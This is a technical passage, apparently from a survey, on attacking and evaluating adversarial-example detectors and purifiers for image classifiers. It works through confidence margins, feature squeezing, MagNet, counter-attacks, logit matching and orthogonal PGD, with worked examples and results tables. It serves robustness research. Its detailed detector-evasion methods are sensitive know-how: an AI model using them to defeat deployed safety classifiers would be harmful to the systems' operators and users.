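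Shared budgets also make it easy to check published results. The FMN paper lists three CIFAR-10 defences with claimed robust accuracies of 44.7%, 62.5% and 67.9%. By 2021 stronger attacks had reduced these to 44.0%, 59.5% and 66.4% at the same budgets. These drops would have been harder to see if each paper had chosen its own budget or reported only a mean distance.

The weak point of measuring at one budget is the choice of budget. RobustBench justifies its choice on the grounds that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the budget. Liang and colleagues object that this would justify other budgets just as well, and say they found no rigorous argument for the usual ones. Cinà and colleagues add that testing only at the usual budget may encourage attacks and defences that work well there but poorly at nearby budgets.

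If the budget is too large, a test cannot distinguish a defence from a weaker one, and earlier work on perceptual attacks had this problem. These attacks measure a change to an image by how much it alters the internal activations of an image-recognition network, and the usual budget was 0.5. Liang and colleagues discovered the problem by searching for the smallest successful changes to 85 images, against a network trained to resist such attacks. All were much smaller than 0.5. At that budget, the solver PWCF fooled the network on every image in a larger test, while three earlier solvers succeeded on 38.5%, 56.8% and 97.0%. The differences between those rates came entirely from the solvers.

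## Detectors tested on barely misclassified inputs

A detector needs some trait that adversarial inputs have and ordinary ones lack. Minimal-perturbation attacks, and penalised attacks with a confidence margin κ of 0, produce examples that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary. A detector can do very well on these examples by using this closeness as the trait, but then miss adversarial examples that lie further past the boundary.

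### Why minimal examples are easy to recognise

For the linear classifier with lead $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of 2.5. The table shows how often the noise changes the label.

| Input | Length of change | Lead | Distance to boundary | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.003% of the time |
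| Minimal example | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Example with κ = 5 | 3 | −5 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Example with κ = 10 | 4 | −10 | 2 | 0.003% |

A detector can separate the minimal example from the original by adding noise a few times and checking whether the label changes. The κ = 10 example is as stable as the original, so this test doesn't separate them, but the attacker has to make a change twice the minimum length.

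Blurring or compressing the image can have the same effect as noise. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 square around it. The blur undid 80% of their low-confidence examples. Examples that survived it needed changes about three times as large.

A detector that learns from data can pick up the same trait without anyone intending it. Suppose a defender trains one on ordinary inputs and κ = 0 examples for the linear classifier. It could learn to flag any lead close to 0, like the made-up detector in the first section. This rule also works on new κ = 0 examples, so testing the detector on a held-out set of them would not reveal that more confident examples evade it.

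### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare a network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. One kind of "squeezer" rounds pixels to fewer brightness levels. Another smooths the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window. If $F(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the squeezers, the detector's score is

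$$s(x) = \max_j \|F(x) - F(q_j(x))\|_1$$

The score is 0 if the outputs are identical and 2 if the network assigns probability 1 to one class before squeezing and to another afterwards. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using unaltered images, setting it so that no more than 5% of them scored above it.

They tested the detector on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. The best combinations of squeezers caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, including every example from the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a short note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same researchers say that squeezing works so well against Carlini–Wagner attacks partly because they change the input so little.

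Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, report that the original tests used κ = 10. A lead of 10 logits gives the wrong class a probability above 99.9%, so the network seems very sure of its mistake, but a mild filter can still undo it. (The margin on CIFAR-10 may have been smaller, since Xu and colleagues give a mean confidence of about 98% there.)

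This detector would have done worse on examples exactly on the decision boundary. If the wrong and right classes each have a probability of one half, and squeezing restores the right class with certainty, the score is 1. That is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector would accept the image. Xu and colleagues chose more confident examples because a system could reject less confident ones for their low confidence alone.

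Sharma and Chen kept the same networks and thresholds and raised κ. They used 100 images per dataset and two penalised attacks, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty. The table gives the share of examples that fooled the classifier and evaded the detector when the target was the next class in numerical order.

| Dataset | κ | Carlini–Wagner: evaded | Mean L2 size | Elastic-net: evaded | Mean L2 size |
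|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 2.75 | 7% | 3.11 |
| MNIST | 20 | 10% | 3.42 | 65% | 3.75 |
| MNIST | 30 | 67% | 3.97 | 97% | 4.45 |
| MNIST | 40 | 97% | 4.94 | 100% | 5.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0% | 0.37 | 10% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 51% | 0.90 | 51% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 98% | 1.95 | 96% | 2.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 4.71 | 100% | 4.47 |

The paper lists sizes even where no example evaded the detector, so the sizes seem to be averages over all examples that fooled the classifier, including those the detector caught.

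The margin had to be so large because the MNIST threshold was only 0.0029. With two classes, the score stays below 0.0029 only if the wrong class still leads by about 6.5 logits after squeezing. The attack therefore has to start with a larger margin than that, since the filter removes some of it.

The elastic-net attack's advantage on MNIST probably comes from one of the squeezers, which turns every pixel fully black or fully white. A change to a black pixel survives this only if it raises the pixel by more than half the brightness range. In untargeted attacks at κ = 10, the Carlini–Wagner examples had a mean L1 size of 21.1 and a mean largest change of 0.57, and none evaded the detector. The elastic-net examples had roughly half the L1 size but a mean largest change of 0.88, and 24% evaded it. Sharma and Chen say the elastic-net attack did better in all cases, but on CIFAR-10 at κ = 50 it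 evaded detection slightly less often, although the gaps of two to four points mean little with 100 images.

A fixed-budget attack also succeeded when given a larger budget. Repeated gradient-sign steps produced untargeted CIFAR-10 examples with a mean L∞ perturbation of 0.07, and all of them evaded the detector. The original test had used a budget of 0.008.

At that smaller budget, the detector already caught only 55% of the examples from the repeated gradient-sign attack. Xu and colleagues' own measurements don't fit their suspicion that larger changes were to blame. These examples had a mean L∞ size of 0.008 and a mean L2 size of 0.37. Carlini–Wagner L∞ examples were larger on both measures, at 0.012 and 0.45 or more, yet the detector caught at least 98% of them. A likelier explanation is that the gradient-sign attack was untargeted, so it could use its budget to push examples deep into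 the nearest wrong class, while the Carlini–Wagner attack had to reach a chosen class and then stopped. The retest is consistent with this, since at κ = 10 on CIFAR-10, 32% of untargeted Carlini–Wagner examples evaded the detector and no targeted ones did.

### MagNet and local intrinsic dimensionality

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface within the space of all possible images. Its detectors are trained without adversarial examples and reject inputs far from that surface. The reformer, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), then moves the remaining inputs towards the surface before the classifier labels them.

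In principle, the defence handles both small and large changes. The reformer should undo a change that only just crosses the boundary. Raising κ helps an example survive reforming, but may move it far enough from natural images for the detectors to flag it. The defence works only if the detectors flag every adversarial example that survives reforming.

Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing on their own collection of adversarial examples, with both defences set to the same false-positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful examples and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 50.5% and feature squeezing caught 61.9%. The examples were not designed to evade either defence.

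Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, then defeated MagNet with only slightly larger changes than an undefended network requires. There was therefore a gap between the changes the reformer could undo and those the detectors could catch. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that changing the norm to $L_1$ also exposed a weakness.

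Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how the data are spread around a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of evenly spread points inside it by 4, or $2^2$, while in a solid it multiplies the number by $2^3$. The growth rate therefore gives a dimension. With distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from an input to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

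$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality of the representations in a network's hidden layers and uses the results to tell adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Its tests included the Carlini–Wagner attack and the fast gradient sign method.

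Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, added two tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One varied the confidence of the adversarial examples, with an attacker who didn't know about the detector. The other used examples transferred from a different network. They concluded from both tests that local intrinsic dimensionality has limited power to characterise adversarial examples, and found it ineffective on the transferred ones.

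Distance from the boundary may explain the transfer result. An attack run on another network stops according to that network's boundary, so the example it produces may lie well past the defended network's boundary. A detector tuned to examples that stop just after crossing will not have been tuned on anything like it. This is only a guess, because local dimensionality doesn't directly measure distance to the boundary.

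### Detection by a second attack

*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that explicitly relies on closeness to the decision boundary. It runs a Carlini–Wagner attack on every incoming image and measures the size of the change needed to alter the label. A small change suggests that someone has already attacked the image. Earlier researchers had found that the method works in practice, and Rottmann and colleagues prove that it must work under certain conditions.

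The proof covers the L2 attack with κ = 0. Once the image is past the decision boundary, the loss term is zero and only the size term has a gradient, which moves the image back towards the original. A successful attack therefore converges to a point on the boundary.

Near the resting point, the network consists of a few linear pieces. If the first attack stopped within ε of that point, and the second uses small enough steps and a large enough penalty weight, the second attack stays within 3ε of it. Running the first attack for longer shrinks ε towards zero, so the change made by the second attack shrinks too. Unattacked images remain some distance from the boundary, so in the limit a threshold on the size of the change perfectly separates attacked images from unattacked ones.

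Rottmann and colleagues measure the separation by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image needs a smaller second change than a randomly chosen original. When both attacks used L2, the AUROC was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. Across all combinations of L0, L2 and L∞, it ranged from 89.2% to 99.7%. At one threshold, the L2 detector caught 4,817 of 5,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 208 of 5,000 originals. The second attack also returned 99.9% of untargeted CIFAR-10 examples to their original class, so the defender could often recover the right label.

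They set the margin κ to 0 in their two-dimensional experiments, used default settings on images, and left higher margins to future work. They expect the attack's examples to remain recognisable at those margins because the attack is efficient.

The mechanism suggests otherwise, because with a positive κ the loss term still has a gradient at the boundary and loses it only when the wrong class leads by κ. The first attack then settles some distance past the boundary, and running it longer doesn't bring the second change down to zero, so this proof no longer applies.

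The extra distance needn't be large. The L2 threshold flagged only 4.2% of originals, so an attacked image evades detection if it lies further from the boundary than the closest 4.2% of ordinary images. In the linear example, matching a typical original required a change twice the minimum length, and a smaller change would pass this threshold. A real network may be harder to attack, because the region of the wrong class can be thin and continuing in the same direction can cross another boundary.

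Existing results support part of this prediction. Rottmann and colleagues note that detectors of this kind catch the Carlini–Wagner attack much more reliably than attacks that make larger changes. This reverses the usual pattern, as one would expect if the detectors respond to closeness to the boundary.

### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

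- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and simply attacks the classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" differently, for an attacker who can learn about the system by sending it queries.

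Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their inventors had believed on the zero-knowledge test, which should be the easiest. One detector, which reads a network's inner layers, had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Some detectors relied on accidental properties of the dataset. One identified adversarial digits by their unusual coefficients on the last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. These coefficients were unusual because the attacks had slightly brightened the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always black. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

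An attacker with perfect knowledge could defeat all ten detectors, usually by including the detector in the attack's objective. The table shows what this required against five of them.

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Result with zero knowledge | Mean L2 size without detector | Mean L2 size to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 | 2.26 |
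| A second network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| A 3×3 blur | MNIST | 80% of examples undone | 2.05 | no increase |

The dropout detector switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the output stays the same, so it too looks for unstable inputs. To evade it, the attack had to fool many random versions of the network at once. On CIFAR-10, this required changes to the input about five times as large as before. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break, although they could still evade it 98% of the time.

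Higher confidence also helped the limited-knowledge attacker. Examples made against one copy of the inner-layer detector evaded another copy 84% of the time at low confidence and 98% of the time at high confidence. The changes in the high-confidence examples were 28% larger.

Carlini and Wagner recommend testing with strong iterative attacks rather than only the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. They ask defenders to show that an attacker who knows the detector also fails, to use datasets other than MNIST, and to publish their code, which had not been published for seven of the ten detectors. They also ask for both detection and false-alarm rates, ideally with the detection rate measured at 1% false alarms. They don't list varying κ among their recommendations, but their results are a good reason to vary it.

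### Are confident examples too visible?

Defenders can reply that an attacker who makes large enough changes will fool anything, but that the images will look suspicious. Xu and colleagues make this argument about an attack from *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) that takes the squeezing detector into account. The untargeted version succeeded on 68% of MNIST digits with no limit on the change and on 1% with an L∞ limit of 0.3.

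On MNIST the reply is largely right. At κ = 40, the Carlini–Wagner examples that targeted the next class had a mean L2 size of 4.94, equivalent to turning 24 black pixels white. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice changes at a mean size of 3.81, and fewer than 70% of the examples targeting the next class evaded feature squeezing until their mean size exceeded that. Sharma and Chen describe their high-κ examples as having minimal visual distortion, but they base this on sample pictures, not a test with people. They concede that their fixed-budget MNIST examples are clearly distorted.

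The limit of 0.3 still makes the test easy for this detector, because its black-and-white squeezer erases any change of that size to a nearly black or nearly white pixel, and most MNIST pixels are one or the other. A limit in L1 or L2 would let the attacker change a few pixels completely, which the squeezer can't undo.

On CIFAR-10 the reply is much weaker. At κ = 30, 78% of untargeted Carlini–Wagner examples evaded the detector at a mean L2 size of 0.71. Carlini and Wagner found changes averaging 1.1 entirely imperceptible on that dataset. But 0.71 exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so someone who accepts that budget could say the result is outside the claim. At κ = 10 the mean size was 0.27, and 32% still evaded the detector.

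These sizes also come from attacks that ignored the detector, and an attacker who knows the detector may need smaller changes. For the blur, raising κ required changes three times as large, while attacking the blurred network directly required no increase. Knowing the detector helped less against feature squeezing on MNIST. The attack of He and colleagues, which took the detector into account, reached the next class on 44% of images at a mean L2 size of 4.14, while raising κ to 30 did so on 67% at 3.97. The better-informed attack probably did worse because rounding pixels to black or white leaves no useful gradient. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack, because either may need the smaller changes.

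### Reporting detection across margins and budgets

A detector's evaluation should report results for a range of κ, starting at 0, and for a range of perturbation budgets in more than one norm. Since κ depends on the scale of the logits, evaluators should choose its range based on how far the correct class's logit exceeds the next highest on unaltered images. If that gap is typically 15, a test that stops at κ = 5 covers only examples that are unusually close to the boundary.

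An evaluator can combine the results at different margins into one robustness curve. Suppose an image evades the detector at κ = 20 with a change of size 3.4, and the detector catches the κ = 40 version, which has size 4.9. The image counts as broken at every budget from 3.4 upwards, including budgets above 4.9, because the attacker can always use the smaller change. Reporting only the κ = 40 result would record the image as safe. The false-alarm rate should stay the same along the curve, since a defender could otherwise improve any point by rejecting a larger share of ordinary images.

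## Attacks that must fool a classifier and a detector at once

Raising κ gets an attack past some detectors, but others also flag misclassifications with unusually high confidence. To evade those, the attacker has to include the detector in the optimisation problem. The objective then needs a weight to balance fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. Fixed-budget attacks had removed the need for a weight between two goals.

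### Why the weight comes back

Let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, and suppose that the detector flags any input with a score above 0. The attacker now has three conditions to meet:

$$g(x+\delta) \le 0, \qquad D(x+\delta) \le 0, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Whichever of $g$ and $D$ the attacker minimises, the other remains as a condition that projection can't easily enforce. Evaluators therefore usually minimise a weighted sum within the budget:

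$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta) + \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

where $L$ is a loss that falls as the classifier errs.

The linear classifier with lead $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$ shows how much an attack's result depends on λ. We add a detector with $D(x) = 1 - x_2$, which flags any input whose second coordinate is below 1. The attack starts from $(1, 2)$ with an L2 budget of 2.5 and uses $g$ as its loss.

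| λ | End point | $g$ | $D$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.50, 0.00) | −2.50 | 1.00 | error, flagged |
| 2 | (−1.08, 0.61) | −1.79 | 0.39 | error, flagged |
| 3 | (−1.37, 1.21) | −0.28 | −0.21 | error, not flagged |
| 5 | (−1.37, 2.79) | 6.05 | −1.79 | right label |

The attack succeeds only if λ is between about 2.69 and 3.13. Multiplying $g$ by 10 changes none of the labels, but it moves that range to about 26.9 to 31.3. The range also depends on the starting point, so an evaluator who uses one λ for a whole test set will probably miss errors.

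At λ = 5 the attack lowered the detector's score from −1 to −1.79, although any score up to 0 would have evaded the detector, and it left the label unchanged. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack does more than it needs to meet one condition while still failing the other. In the λ = 0 row, the attack does more than it needs to fool the classifier but fails to fool the detector.

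Both functions here are linear, so a suitable λ exists and a search can find it. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that a neural network's gradients change during the attack, so λ has to suit both the start and the end. In the worst case, no constant value works throughout.

### Two tests meant to catch both weak and strong examples

Two defences from 2019 made it especially hard to fool the classifier and the detector at once, because each aimed to catch adversarial examples both near the decision boundary and far past it.

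*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines two checks. The first adds Gaussian noise to the input and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much. The second runs an attack on the input and rejects it if the attack needs too many gradient steps to change the label. Yu and colleagues argue that natural images lie close to wrong classes, but only in a few directions, which a gradient can find and random noise almost never hits. An ordinary photograph should therefore keep similar class probabilities under noise but change label after a few attack steps. An adversarial example just past the boundary should fail the noise check, and one deep inside the wrong class should fail the second check because it needs too many steps.

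They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet images. When their attack also optimised for stability under noise, the noise check stopped separating attacked images from natural ones after about 100 attack steps. From about the same point, attacked images began to need more steps to change class than natural images did. After 400 attack steps, the middle ranges of these step counts hardly overlapped between the two groups. Against an attack with terms for both checks, Yu and colleagues report a worst-case detection rate of 49% on ImageNet, with 20% false alarms.

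Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use a single statistic. If the network predicts class $p$, the test measures how much $p$'s lead over another class $z$ shrinks on average when noise η is added:

$$s_z(x) = \big(f_p(x) - f_z(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[f_p(x+\eta) - f_z(x+\eta)\big]$$

The detector standardises this number for each pair of classes and flags the input if any $s_z$ exceeds its threshold. Roth and colleagues reasoned that noise partly undoes an attack, so the scores move back towards the right class. The class with the largest excess therefore also indicates the right label. They report that the test caught 99% of projected gradient descent (PGD) examples on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 1% false alarms, and that an attacker who knew about it could not evade it.

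These made-up numbers show how one statistic can catch both kinds of example, with a threshold of 2:

| Input | Lead of the predicted class | Average lead under noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimal example | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Very confident example | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Example with an ordinary lead | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The test relies on the network's curvature. For a linear classifier, zero-mean noise raises the lead as much as it lowers it, so the average drop is always zero.

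### Choosing an objective for each defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented both of these defences and eleven others from leading machine-learning conferences, mostly by replacing complicated objectives with simpler ones. Nearly all of the papers proposing these defences had already included adaptive attacks.

The usual attacks produce examples that are abnormal under the test of Roth and colleagues. PGD examples have too large a lead, and minimal-perturbation examples are too unstable. Averaging PGD's gradients over many noise samples makes its examples more stable, but their lead is still too large. The attacker needs an example whose lead and stability resemble those of a natural image, as in the last row of the table.

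They obtained one by copying the logits of a natural image. For an input $x$, they chose a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the full list of logits. If the match is close, the network gives the wrong label with an ordinary amount of confidence, so a single objective serves both goals and there is no λ to choose.

Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for the setup that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, which was CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The logit-matching attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its examples. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching objective over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate. Roth and colleagues had also used averaging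 in their own tests, but with the standard objective.

Logit matching probably works less well on an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a network produce another image's logits with a small change to its input. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

The defence of Yu and colleagues counts gradient steps, and attacking it needed a different approach because that count has no useful gradient. The original attack combined one term to fool the classifier, one for stability under noise, and two to make the label change after a single gradient step. Only the classifier term had a weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term dominated the others and that the attack therefore barely addressed the detector.

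They replaced the four-term objective with a search along a line. First they ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confident adversarial example $x'$. Then they looked at mixtures of it and the original,

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1 - \alpha)x$$

for a point that passes both checks. If a mixture was stable under noise but took too many steps to change class, they moved it closer to the boundary. If it changed class quickly but was unstable, they moved it away from the boundary. If it failed both checks, they started again with a new $x'$. This binary search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either.

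The step count was also a poor measure of distance because it depended heavily on the network's confidence. Yu and colleagues' program followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller when a network is confident and close to 1 when it is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign, but they did not test this.

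In a third case, the attack's objective could waste perturbation even though it had no λ. The defence had a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and it checked an input only with the detector for the class the classifier predicted. The original attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. It could therefore use perturbation on the "truck" detector when the classifier had predicted "ship". Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class, pushed the classifier past a small margin κ, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

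The margin could be small because this defence ignores the classifier's confidence. Against Roth and colleagues' test, a small margin would probably have produced an adversarial example that stops fooling the classifier when noise is added.

### Selective and orthogonal updates

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and that evaluators can't apply a standard collection of attacks such as AutoAttack directly to detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues nevertheless looked for a method that would work on many detectors with few changes, and they describe two versions of it.

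Selective gradient descent works on one goal at a time. Each step uses

$$u = \begin{cases} \nabla L(x) & \text{if the classifier is still right} \\ \nabla D(x) & \text{if the classifier is wrong} \end{cases}$$

and moves against $u$, then projects the result back inside the budget. (Their experiments are targeted, so there "wrong" means that the classifier outputs the chosen class.) The attack stops working on the classifier as soon as it has an error, so it doesn't spend budget on making the error more confident.

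But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step may undo the one before. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the part of a step that would affect the other goal:

$$u = \begin{cases} \nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla D}{\|\nabla D\|^2}\,\nabla D & \text{if the classifier is still right} \\[2ex] \nabla D - \dfrac{\nabla D \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if the classifier is wrong} \end{cases}$$

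To a first approximation, moving against the first expression leaves the detector's score unchanged, and moving against the second leaves the classifier's loss unchanged.

In the linear example, $\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla D = (0, -1)$. Suppose the attack has reached the minimal example $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which the detector flags with a score of 0.6. The classifier is wrong, so the orthogonal update is

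$$(0, -1) - \frac{-4}{25}(3, 4) = (0.48, -0.36)$$

Moving against this vector takes the input up and to the left, along the decision boundary. After a distance of 1 it reaches $(-1, 1)$, where $g$ and $D$ are both 0. The resulting change, of length 2.24, is the smallest that produces an unflagged error. A selective step from the same starting point would go straight up, raising $g$ by 4 per unit of distance and restoring the correct label.

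The orthogonal update doesn't always do better. At the original input $(1, 2)$ the classifier is right, and the update is

$$(3, 4) - \frac{-4}{1}(0, -1) = (3, 0)$$

The orthogonal attack therefore moves left and keeps the detector's score at −1, although the score could safely rise to 0. With a budget of 2.5, it gets stuck at $(-1.5, 2)$, where $g$ is still 2.5. The selective attack, with steps of length 0.5, goes back and forth across the boundary but finds an unflagged error on its fourteenth step, near $(-1.32, 1.07)$. With a budget of 3.5, the orthogonal attack succeeds in 7 steps and the selective attack in 13.

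### Results on four image detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested the two attacks on four published detectors:

- The Honeypot defence trains "trapdoors" into the network, which are small patterns that push an image strongly towards a class. Gradient attacks tend to find these patterns, and the detector looks for the internal activity they cause.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial inputs from the activity of the first network's dense layers.
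- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which sees a wavelet-transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, using methods for finding messages hidden in images.

An attack succeeded if the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the image. The table gives success rates when the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images. The "reported" column comes from the defences' own evaluations, and the other columns come from attacks at two L∞ budgets.

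| Detector | Reported | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.031 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 100% |

Neither version was better in every case. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget, the selective attack succeeded more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack. This may be because, as in the linear example, an update that protects the detector's score can run out of budget before it causes an error. Against the Honeypot defence, the orthogonal attack did better when the detector was much stricter. When the detector flagged half of all ordinary images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the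 time at ε = 0.01, compared with 50.5% for the selective attack.

These results are strong evidence that the detectors don't provide the protection their inventors claimed. They are weaker evidence about λ, because they are compared with published success rates, not with a carefully tuned weighted sum on the same models. The steganalysis result also concerns a modified detector, in which Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original group of classifiers with a small neural network and used only the simpler of two sets of pixel statistics.

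They warn against applying their attack blindly to new defences. Tramèr and colleagues give the general reason: for any particular attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

### ZeroPur's weighted attack

A purifier alters each input to remove a possible attack before the classifier labels it. Since it rejects nothing, the attacker only needs the classifier to mislabel the purified image. Evaluators have nonetheless tested purifiers with the same kind of weighted sum.

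Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, noticed that attacks on a classifier also raise a second loss, which is low when different crops and colourings of an image have similar representations. Their defence changes the input to bring this second loss back down. To attack it, they maximised the classifier's loss minus $\lambda_s$ times the second loss. They call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker, because the defence can repair the image if the attacker ignores the second loss, but keeping that loss low leaves less of the perturbation budget for fooling the classifier.

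Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, make much the same argument about a purifier that needs no training. Its first stage, Guided Shift, repeatedly adjusts the image so that the classifier's internal representation of it moves closer to that of a blurred copy. The second stage continues in the direction the first stage found. With an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, they report 69.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

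Their defence-aware attack maximises

$$\ell(x+\delta) + \lambda_a \cos\big(r(x+\delta),\, r(\mathrm{blur}(x+\delta))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $r$ is the internal representation, and cos is the cosine similarity. If an image and its blurred copy already have the same representation, Guided Shift has nothing to correct. Liu and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD with values of $\lambda_a$ from 0 to $10^4$. As $\lambda_a$ rose, ZeroPur's advantage over the undefended classifier shrank, but the undefended classifier also got more images right. The strongest attack was at $\lambda_a = 0$. They conclude that it isn't worth the attacker's while to account for the defence.

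With this objective and this number of steps, a larger weight $\lambda_a$ made the attack weaker, but the experiment can't show that knowing the defence is useless. An attacker who knows about ZeroPur can still use the $\lambda_a = 0$ examples, so the extra knowledge can't make the best available attack worse. If accuracy rises with $\lambda_a$, the weighted sum is a poor measure of what the attacker needs.

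The attacker succeeds if the purified image keeps its wrong label, but neither term measures this directly. The first concerns the image before purification, and the second rewards a perfect match with the blurred copy, which the attacker doesn't need. At $\lambda_a = 10^4$ the second term dominates the objective, which helps explain why the attack rarely fools the classifier. This could be the kind of perturbation waste that Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

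A curve with one accuracy per weight can also understate how many images an attacker can break. Suppose that $\lambda_a = 0$ breaks images 1 and 2 out of five, $\lambda_a = 1$ breaks images 2 and 3, and $\lambda_a = 10$ breaks only image 4. The lowest accuracy on the curve is 60%, but an attacker who tries all three weights breaks four of the five images, which leaves 20%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the best attack for each image before averaging, as in the 20% figure.

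Liu and colleagues' results with another attack contradict their conclusion and show that accounting for the defence was worthwhile. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier on the image but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged, so it approximately optimises the loss on the purified image. Under BPDA with 40 steps, ZeroPur's robust accuracy fell to 39.5% on the ResNet-18 classifier and to 34.4% on a larger one that had scored 68.6% under AutoAttack. With classifiers trained on heavily altered images, the drop was smaller, from 83.8% to 70.4% on ResNet-18.

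The BPDA figures may still be too high, because Guided Shift starts by adding random noise and the attack as described does not average over it. The AutoAttack figures seem to come from attacks on the classifier alone. In the same comparison, blurring each ImageNet image gave an ordinary classifier 60.4% robust accuracy, well above the adversarially trained models. That would be hard to explain if the attack had accounted for the blur.

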